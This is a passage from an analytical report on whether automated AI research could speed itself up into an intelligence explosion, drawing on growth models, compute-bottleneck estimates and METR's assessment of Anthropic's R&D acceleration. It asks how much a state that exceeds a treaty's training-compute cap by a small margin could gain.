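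Ord models the loop as a series of turns, each with its own duration. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the turns shorten towards zero fast enough. If every turn takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot do this, no matter how much each turn adds.

An older example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how automated research could speed itself up. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast on the new ones. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so any number of doublings would take less than four years. But no factory can produce a new generation of chips in an hour, so the sequence must eventually break down.

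Ord therefore thinks progress is more likely to accelerate while automation shortens the loop, then settle into very fast but steady exponential growth once the loop can get no shorter. It would eventually level off as AI systems approach some upper limit.

This is a serious problem for the fastest forecasts. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles in about 15 days. At that pace, if every cycle of the loop needed a three-month training run, each run would have to deliver about six doublings. Otherwise, most of the gains would have to come from changes developers can make without a new run.

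Ord allows that automated research could still be fast. He gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the capability would increase about 310-fold, but it would not approach infinity at any finite date. He also warns that making today's progress ten times as fast could be dangerous, even if it never accelerated after that.

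Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is. His analysis also implies that measuring r over a few years can't settle whether growth reaches infinity, because that depends on the entire course of the loop. An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against one. Ord suggests that governments could also require leading developers to report their generation times.

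### Cheaper researchers or better ones?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, rejects the standard equation, which adds up all research effort into one number, E. He argues that if this were right, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

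Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. AI progress helps by increasing *capability*, which he defines as the share of tasks AI can do, and *efficiency*, the research output that a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. The tasks depend on each other, so doing one extremely well doesn't make up for neglecting another.

Progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency rises but capability doesn't, the company has a vast number of automated researchers waiting for humans to finish the remaining tasks. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the company spreads an automated workforce of fixed size over more tasks while ideas get harder to find.

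Each side has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Efficiency returns are

r_E = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Capability returns are

r_C = growth rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At a σ of 0, there is no substitution, and r_C is at its lowest.

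Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth gives the most weight to how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score has fallen. He combines this with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5x annually. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown at about 0.86 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r_E of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

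He measures capability with METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. He estimates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Counting only the part of the increase in the horizon that came from better software, he gets an r_C of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

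Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Only the capability return does in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

He is more confident that efficiency is usually the bottleneck, since r_E is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about a 30% compute margin. Extra training compute mainly makes a model more capable, but the loop is more likely to stall because automated researchers are too expensive to run.

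But the evidence for high capability returns is thin. Tadepalli estimates the distribution of long tasks from only 15 tasks that took humans more than four hours, and nobody has measured σ for AI research. He also treats AI that surpasses the best humans at a task as only more efficient at it, which leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgement about what to research drives the explosion.

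The efficiency estimate is just as sensitive to the choice of data. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure instead of growth at the leading companies would put r_E above 4. If research effort includes experiment compute, as in the upper end of Tadepalli's range, r_E falls to 0.8.

Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should focus on slowing efficiency gains. At his central estimate, lowering r_E by about 6% would stop the loop from accelerating. At the top of his interval, the cut would have to be 60%, so a treaty designed around the central estimate could easily fall short.

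A cap on training compute might itself help prevent automated research from speeding itself up. One of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates, from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, counts only the gains that don't depend on larger training runs, and it gives a growth rate of 0.09 a year. Using only that figure, r_E would be about 0.1, and any speedup from automated research would fade very quickly. This estimate of r_E is probably too low, because a developer could stay under the cap and still improve post-training and data, which those experiments left out.

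## Could a shortage of compute for experiments stop the loop?

A shortage of compute for experiments could keep automated research from speeding itself up. Nobody knows whether it would, because the main attempt to measure the effect produced two opposite results.

The growth equation in its simplest form assumes that research requires only thinking, so more automated researchers mean faster progress. But machine learning researchers can rarely tell which of their ideas work by reasoning alone. They train a model with the new method and compare it with one trained the old way, which requires chips. If a company set a million automated researchers to work on its present chips, many of them might spend their time waiting for test runs. As the easy ideas ran out, each new one would also take more tests.

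The automated researchers run on chips too, so they compete with their own experiments for compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on how much of any company's research budget goes to running such systems.

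### How far can thinking replace test runs?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are thinking and experiment compute, whereas in Tadepalli's σ they were different research tasks. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other.

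Suppose that research speed depends equally on thinking (L) and experiment compute (K), and that today L, K and the speed are all 1. The standard formula is

speed = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table keeps the chips fixed and increases only the thinking.

| σ | Speed with 100 times the thinking | Speed with a million times the thinking | Ceiling |
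|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

At a σ of 0.5, a million times as much thinking only doubles the speed of research. The rows for σ values of 0.83 and 1 are fairly close at 100 times as much thinking but very far apart at a million times. A mild bottleneck would therefore allow fast progress at first and limit it later.

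Economists have estimated σ for workers and machinery in other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) translates the usual range into ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. In the industrial data, the ratio of workers to machinery varies only about twofold, while automated research could increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. The data also describe firms that hired more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. AI companies can also do things a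 washing-machine factory can't, such as running smaller tests or stopping unpromising ones early.

These objections to using factory data are reasonable, but they don't provide a better estimate. Forethought's own range for σ, between about 0.83 and 1, comes mainly from the judgement that a ceiling below 30 times today's speed is implausible. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

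### What σ does to the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu worked out when the loop accelerates for each range of σ, assuming that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed.

If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the returns to research effort (r) exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, more thinking always helps, but only in proportion to its weight in research, so r multiplied by that weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort runs into the ceiling, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of humans would then already be making accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

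The middle case is demanding too. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a weight of one third, the central estimate of r for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and even the top of its interval drops from 3.2 to just under 1.1.

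Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 includes an adjustment for limited experiment compute. Tadepalli made no such adjustment. He notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves a full account of it to later work. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, and that share is probably too high if experiments are a real constraint.

### What four companies' spending suggests

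To estimate σ for AI research itself, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded when chips became cheaper. Suppose the price of compute halves and pay stays the same. If σ is 0.5, a company that minimises its costs buys about 1.4 times as much compute per employee, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much, and the share grows. In general,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

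where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is pay and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

The data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. The estimated σ is 2.58, so halving the price of compute would lead a company to use six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, thinking can easily replace experiment compute.

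Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. They measured the number of these near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

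Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which may help explain why the second estimate fits the data almost perfectly.

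Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio, with 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The two figures probably differ because their sources classify large development runs differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

The method also assumes that each company bought the mix of staff and chips that gave it the most research for its money. A company that could not hire fast enough, or that got chips through a deal with an investor, would not fit that assumption. The estimate of 2.58 does not account for better software getting more out of each operation, which made compute cheaper than rental prices suggest. Correcting for this would move the estimate closer to 1, but not below it.

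Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of the 2026 paper led by Cunningham, which calls their findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest σ is low.

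### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The two estimates differ because they depend on different assumptions about whether better software lets experiments use less compute. If it does, a shortage of chips matters much less.

Suppose software becomes twice as efficient and researchers can learn what they need from test models of a fixed capability. The same chips can then run twice as many tests and twice as many automated researchers. Since both inputs double, total research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the loop accelerates whenever r exceeds 1. But if test models have to keep up with the best models, the chips can run no more full-size tests than before, because better software raises the capability of the test models and the best models together.

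Forethought doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell sharply. Forethought argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

The argument is weaker than it looks. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress came from running old ideas at a larger scale. If so, the discovery of new ideas could have slowed even while the trend stayed steady.

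A treaty that limits training runs but not experiments would ease the shortage of compute for near-frontier experiments. The cap would fix the size of the largest legal run, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x a year. If research compute grew at the same rate, legal developers could run about 3.3 times as many cap-sized tests each year as the year before.

### Small tests and large gains

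*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. To find how much compute each one took to develop, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100-equivalents of hardware, or no more total compute than training GPT-2 took in 2019. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check the quality of the result. Some of those still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The transformer paper, by contrast, reports work on a single machine with less than a tenth of the processing power of one H100.

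Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This probably holds for a cap on the size of training runs. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required rose about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the median requirement would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is 1% of the compute allowed for a single training run under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

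His figures probably understate how much compute it took to find these innovations. They leave out failed ideas and experiments that nobody published, innovations that companies kept secret, and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. But researchers with fewer chips might have reached the same results with less compute, for example by stopping weak experiments sooner.

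Checks at scale matter because small tests can mislead. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues discuss a 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from small models. The error mattered little at small scale but more as models grew. By the paper's extrapolation, using the corrected 2022 rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets.

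Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might perform worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Researchers limited to small tests would throw those methods away.

The improvements that small tests do reveal tend to be modest. Most of the individual changes in the same experiments gave a gain of less than 2x, and the gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains come to 21.7x over the older LSTM design, but the combined changes gave 7.9x. Automated researchers who found hundreds of small improvements in parallel would probably gain less from combining them than the individual results suggested.

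Barnett's count and these findings are compatible. The transformer is on Barnett's list of inventions that took little compute, and it is also the method whose advantage grew most with scale. Its inventors could show on one machine that it worked, but nobody could have measured there how large its advantage would become. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, compares the two papers and adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. He concludes that nobody has publicly established how severely compute limits frontier research.

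Small experiments are enough to generate candidates, but large ones are needed to choose between them. Whether a million automated researchers would have to wait for compute depends on how well they could predict large-scale results from small tests. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their model as a multiplier. If researchers can learn everything they need from tests a thousandth the size of a full run, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed multiplier doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. But if automated researchers kept getting better at such predictions, the multiplier would rise with their ability, and they would need less compute to learn the same things.

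### Training time

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, the loop could slow because each new model takes months to train. Late in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the doubling time is 15 days, so the methods used in a three-month training run would be six doublings out of date by the time it finished.

A developer's simplest response would be to train for less time. A shorter run uses less compute but can start later, with better methods. On a fixed set of chips, the effective compute of a run that ends on a given day is proportional to

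T × e^(−gT)

where T is the length of the run and g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The best length is T = 1/g. If methods improve 6x a year, that is nearly seven months. If efficiency doubles every 15 days, it is 22 days, and the resulting model has almost six times the effective compute of one that trained for 90 days and finished at the same time.

Faster progress therefore leads to shorter runs, and three months is not a fixed minimum for each turn of the loop. But cutting a run from 90 days to 22 gives up about three quarters of its training compute, and the developer has to keep shortening its runs as progress speeds up. The formula also assumes that researchers can keep finding better methods without larger runs, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle, and it leaves out the time needed to test and prepare each model.

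This affects the value of cheating. Suppose a developer's chips take 90 days to reach the cap. Once 22-day runs are best, the developer uses about a quarter of the compute the cap allows, so exceeding the cap by 30% would not help it. The cap would matter again if the developer could put four times as many chips on the run.

The extra time a longer run takes matters at today's pace too. A cheater with the same chips as its rival needs 27 more days to make a 90-day run 30% larger. If methods improve 6x a year, the 30% margin is worth 1.8 months of progress, and the longer run uses up half of that.

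Developers can also keep improving a finished model by giving it more post-training, better tools or more time to reason, or by reducing the compute it needs to run so that the same chips support more copies. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so a company could run fewer of them as researchers.

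Some of these shortcuts have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run. Software that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can get at most twice as fast. Likewise, if two steps each take half of the compute and AI systems can improve only one, total efficiency can at most double, even if the improved step no longer needs any compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the parts AI cannot improve begin to dominate.

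### What a cheater could gain

If experiments are the bottleneck, a better model speeds up research only a little, and a developer that exceeds the cap by 30% has the same number of chips for experiments as before. It may even be slightly worse off, because if its tests must grow in proportion to its larger model, each one takes 1.3 times as much compute and it can run 23% fewer.

If the cheater also had 30% more compute for experiments, it would do research at most 30% faster, and its advantage in methods would level off. Its cumulative research effort would settle at about 1.3 times its rival's, and its algorithmic efficiency at 1.3^r times its rival's, or 1.44 times if r is 1.4. This assumes that both states' compute keeps growing at the same rate and that the rival copies nothing. Any copying would shrink the advantage.

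A small secret project would do much worse. With 1% of the legal sector's chips, it could run about 1% as many experiments, and better software would not help it catch up if useful experiments had to grow with the largest models. It would depend on methods the legal sector had already tested at scale.

Even if thinking can replace experiments, a small project starts out behind. Its automated researchers need chips too, so with 1% of the legal sector's chips and the same software, it has about 1% of the research effort. But software matters far more in this case than when thinking can't replace experiments. If the project made its researchers ten times as efficient while the legal sector's stayed the same, it would have about 10% of the legal sector's effort. The gap in the speed of progress is smaller if parallel research has diminishing returns. With a λ of 0.5, 1% of the effort produces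 progress at 10% of the legal sector's speed.

If experiments are the bottleneck, treaty limits can slow legal research without giving a small project much chance to overtake it, because the project lacks the chips to test its ideas. If thinking can replace experiments, the same limits could let a project with few chips and good automated researchers pull ahead. The overshooting developer also has more to gain in that case, but only if a model trained with 30% more compute is a noticeably better researcher.

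## Would a slightly larger model be much better at AI research?

A model trained with 30% more compute would probably be only slightly better at AI research. The available figures suggest it would make research roughly 4–17% more productive. The gain could be much larger if AI systems were already doing nearly all the research, because a small difference in capability could then remove most of the work left to humans.

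### How much better does a model have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much each increase in capability must add to research before progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They treat the feedback between better models and better methods as a loop with several links.

Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in capability led to methods that were 0.5% more efficient, and that a 1% gain in efficiency made the next model 1.4% more capable. The strength would be 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so a 1% gain in capability would lead to a further gain of 0.7%, then 0.49%, shrinking each round. If the strength were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

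Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links by r, the returns to research effort, which already reflects how much harder new ideas get to find. Progress accelerates if

r × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling the efficiency of AI methods raises capability as much as doubling compute does. The condition then holds if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

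A model that is one point better makes research 15% more productive. If r is 1, that eventually makes methods 15% more efficient, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point, so each one-point gain leads to another.

One point is a small step, equal to the improvement from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

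Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity has been about 9% a point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to a further improvement of a little over half a point, so each round of the loop adds less than the last.

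They treat this as a rough calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the gain from the latest point. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

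Reasonable changes to the assumptions could reverse the result. If r is 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the threshold drops from 15% to 8%, and a gain of 9% is enough. But the fourfold figure describes engineers' own work, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% a point, which is well below either threshold.

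The condition also leaves out revenue. In a fuller version of the model, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. A cap on training compute would block part of this feedback loop. An overshooting developer could still spend its revenue on chips for experiments, but a secret project with no customers would have no revenue.

### What would a 30% margin add?

Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss treaties, but their figures can be combined with a few assumptions to estimate what a margin is worth. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year while effective compute grows 15-fold, with compute growing 5x and methods improving 3x. Dividing 15 by ln(15) gives 5.5 points for each factor of e, so

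points gained = 5.5 × ln(m)

A margin of 1.3 gives the cheater about 1.5 points, and a margin of 2 gives it about 3.8. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, the cheater's research is about 13% more productive than its rival's in the first case and 39% in the second.

The table shows how much these results depend on the gain per point.

| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Gain from m = 1.3 | Gain from m = 2 |
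|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 12% |
| 9% | 13% | 39% |
| 15% | 23% | 71% |
| 25% | 38% | 136% |

The other assumptions matter less. Using Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 instead of 5.5 raises the 13% to 16%. If methods improve 10x a year instead of 3x, each factor of e in effective compute accounts for a smaller part of the 15 points, and the 13% falls to 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate the gain per point, which gives a lower figure. They compare having better automated researchers with having more of them. Older work on trading training compute for running compute implies that one ECI point is worth 15–30% more copies. To get the effect on research as a whole, they multiply this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share were 10%, one point would add 1.5–3%. Reaching 15% would take a share of more than half, even at the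 top of the range. The range is shaky because it comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and models. Still, the method shows why the gain per point should rise as companies spend more of their research budgets on running AI.

METR's time horizons offer a slightly different way to estimate the cheater's advantage. In the study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 30% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 13%. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the research work that only humans can do. Together, these figures mean the cheater's model would leave humans about 14% less work. If human work sets the pace, research would go about 17% faster. That is close to the 13% above, although Tadepalli's estimate rests on very few long tasks.

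A margin would be worth more if better methods pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, C) × C

where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Once A exceeds C, better methods add nothing until compute grows. Under a fixed cap, the compliant state would eventually get stuck, and the cheater's model would stay 1.3², or 1.69, times as capable however long the rival kept working. The case is probably too extreme for a treaty that lasts. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because their companies kept enlarging the runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work at the permitted size.

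### What have AI companies measured?

The estimate of 9% per point relies on engineers' judgements of their own productivity, which are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording of the questions and earlier findings that people are poor at judging their own gains from AI.

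The pace of a whole company's progress is a better measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold Anthropic has set itself for dramatic acceleration. Overall capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI systems were speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The systems were then doing 26% of its research and development work with only broad supervision. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one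 of Anthropic's own indicators.

METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. It draws on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

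METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so the finding is weak evidence about a developer whose compute a treaty has frozen.

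There are good reasons to doubt the size of the speed-up. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that other analyses of the data give between 1.1x and 2.9x, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4x. The 1.4x figure would matter for a treaty, since a cheater's rivals would not necessarily speed up as much as Anthropic did.

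Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access and free use of their models.

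The trend supports METR's conclusion somewhat, although the estimates overlap in data and method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces Anthropic's published estimates from at least 1.5x in one autumn model report to about 1.7x in a later one. METR's 1.9x is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

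### How much more productive are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that gain from the company's pace. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the gain comes from AI. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in software research, the gain in labour productivity must be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. She thinks the figure needed today may be about 10 because the easy ideas are running out.

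Anthropic's staff do report gains of that size. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

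Even a 12-fold gain might not meet Cunningham and colleagues' original threshold of 15% per ECI point. The gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would average 15% a point only if the newest model were no more than about 18 points ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points ahead, and Anthropic's best internal models are considerably stronger. The most recent points could be worth more than the average, though. A rise from a sixfold to a 12-fold gain works out to 15% a point if the two models are five points apart, and 7% if they are ten points apart.

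Researchers at OpenAI seem to value their AI systems much less than these figures suggest. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reports asking researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of the team's staff and 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the agents make labour about 1.7 times as productive, far below the earlier figure of 12. People may be reluctant to say they would give up most of their colleagues, and the companies may also differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely much on either number.

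OpenAI also estimated how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours, or about three percentage points a month for both. At 15 ECI points a year, a 30% margin equals about 1.2 months of progress. If OpenAI's models were improving at that pace, a cheater's agents would succeed on about 50% of the shorter tasks when its rival's succeeded on 46%.

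### Does research ability jump at a threshold?

A sudden jump in research ability would make a small compute lead much more valuable, but measurements so far suggest a gradual rise. Cunningham and colleagues find that the ECI rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's success rates rose over months without an obvious break.

The gradual rise may consist of many small jumps. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run models efficiently. If each kind of work becomes worth handing to agents at a different time, total productivity rises fairly smoothly, and an extra 1.5 ECI points would bring forward only one or two of these changes.

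The exception is the end of the process. If AI systems do their share of the research instantly while humans do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of one divided by the human share. That factor is only 1.35 when humans do 74% of the work. Now suppose that each extra ECI point moves two more percentage points of the work from humans to AI, so that a 1.3-point lead moves about three.

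| Human share, rival | Human share, cheater | Rival's speed-up | Cheater's speed-up | Cheater's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 20% | 17% | 5.0 | 5.9 | 18% |
| 10% | 7% | 10 | 14 | 43% |
| 4% | 1% | 25 | 100 | 300% |

The same three percentage points give the cheater almost no advantage at first but a fourfold advantage at the end. This is the strongest argument for worrying about a small margin, but it assumes that AI takes over work at a steady rate until none is left, and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest. If each ECI point instead removes a fixed fraction of the remaining human work, as Tadepalli's estimate implies, the cheater's advantage is 17% at every stage. A shortage of compute for experiments could also keep research from ever getting 100 times as fast.

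A cheater might also get its jump in only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities, such as optimising software against a clear score, are more likely to accelerate first than broad ones that matter across the economy. A model that passed the threshold for tuning algorithms could still lack the judgement to find a major new method, and the cheater's lead might not produce anything of military or economic use.

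Even a steep threshold helps the cheater only while it lies between the two models, which are about 1.5 ECI points apart with a margin of 1.3. Before the cheater reaches the threshold, neither state benefits from it. The rival closes the gap with better methods in three weeks to three months. If AI has already made methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for both states, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, the rival needs correspondingly less time.

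The gain in that period could be large. If methods improve 6x a year, the rival's model would pass the same threshold 1.8 months after the cheater's. At four times the rival's speed, the cheater would do as much research in that time as the rival would in about seven months at its original pace. The rival's research would then speed up about as much as the cheater's had.

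## What happens to a head start once research is automated?

Once both states have automated their research, a head start stays about the same length in months but can turn into a much larger capability gap. A 30% margin, equivalent to 1.7 months today, could become a nearly sevenfold gap within 18 months if research accelerates about as fast as in the central forecasts. If research doesn't accelerate, the gap stays at 30% or shrinks.

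### The rival retraces the leader's path

The growth equation for fully automated research is

g = k × A^(λ−β)

where g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A), and λ−β is positive when the returns to research effort (r) exceed 1. Suppose that two developers have the same chips and do research equally well, and that neither copies from the other. Then k is the same for both, and the growth rate depends only on how efficient a developer's software already is. The date plays no part.

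When the rival reaches the efficiency that the leader had 1.7 months ago, its software therefore improves exactly as fast as the leader's did then. The rival goes through the leader's whole history with the same delay (L):
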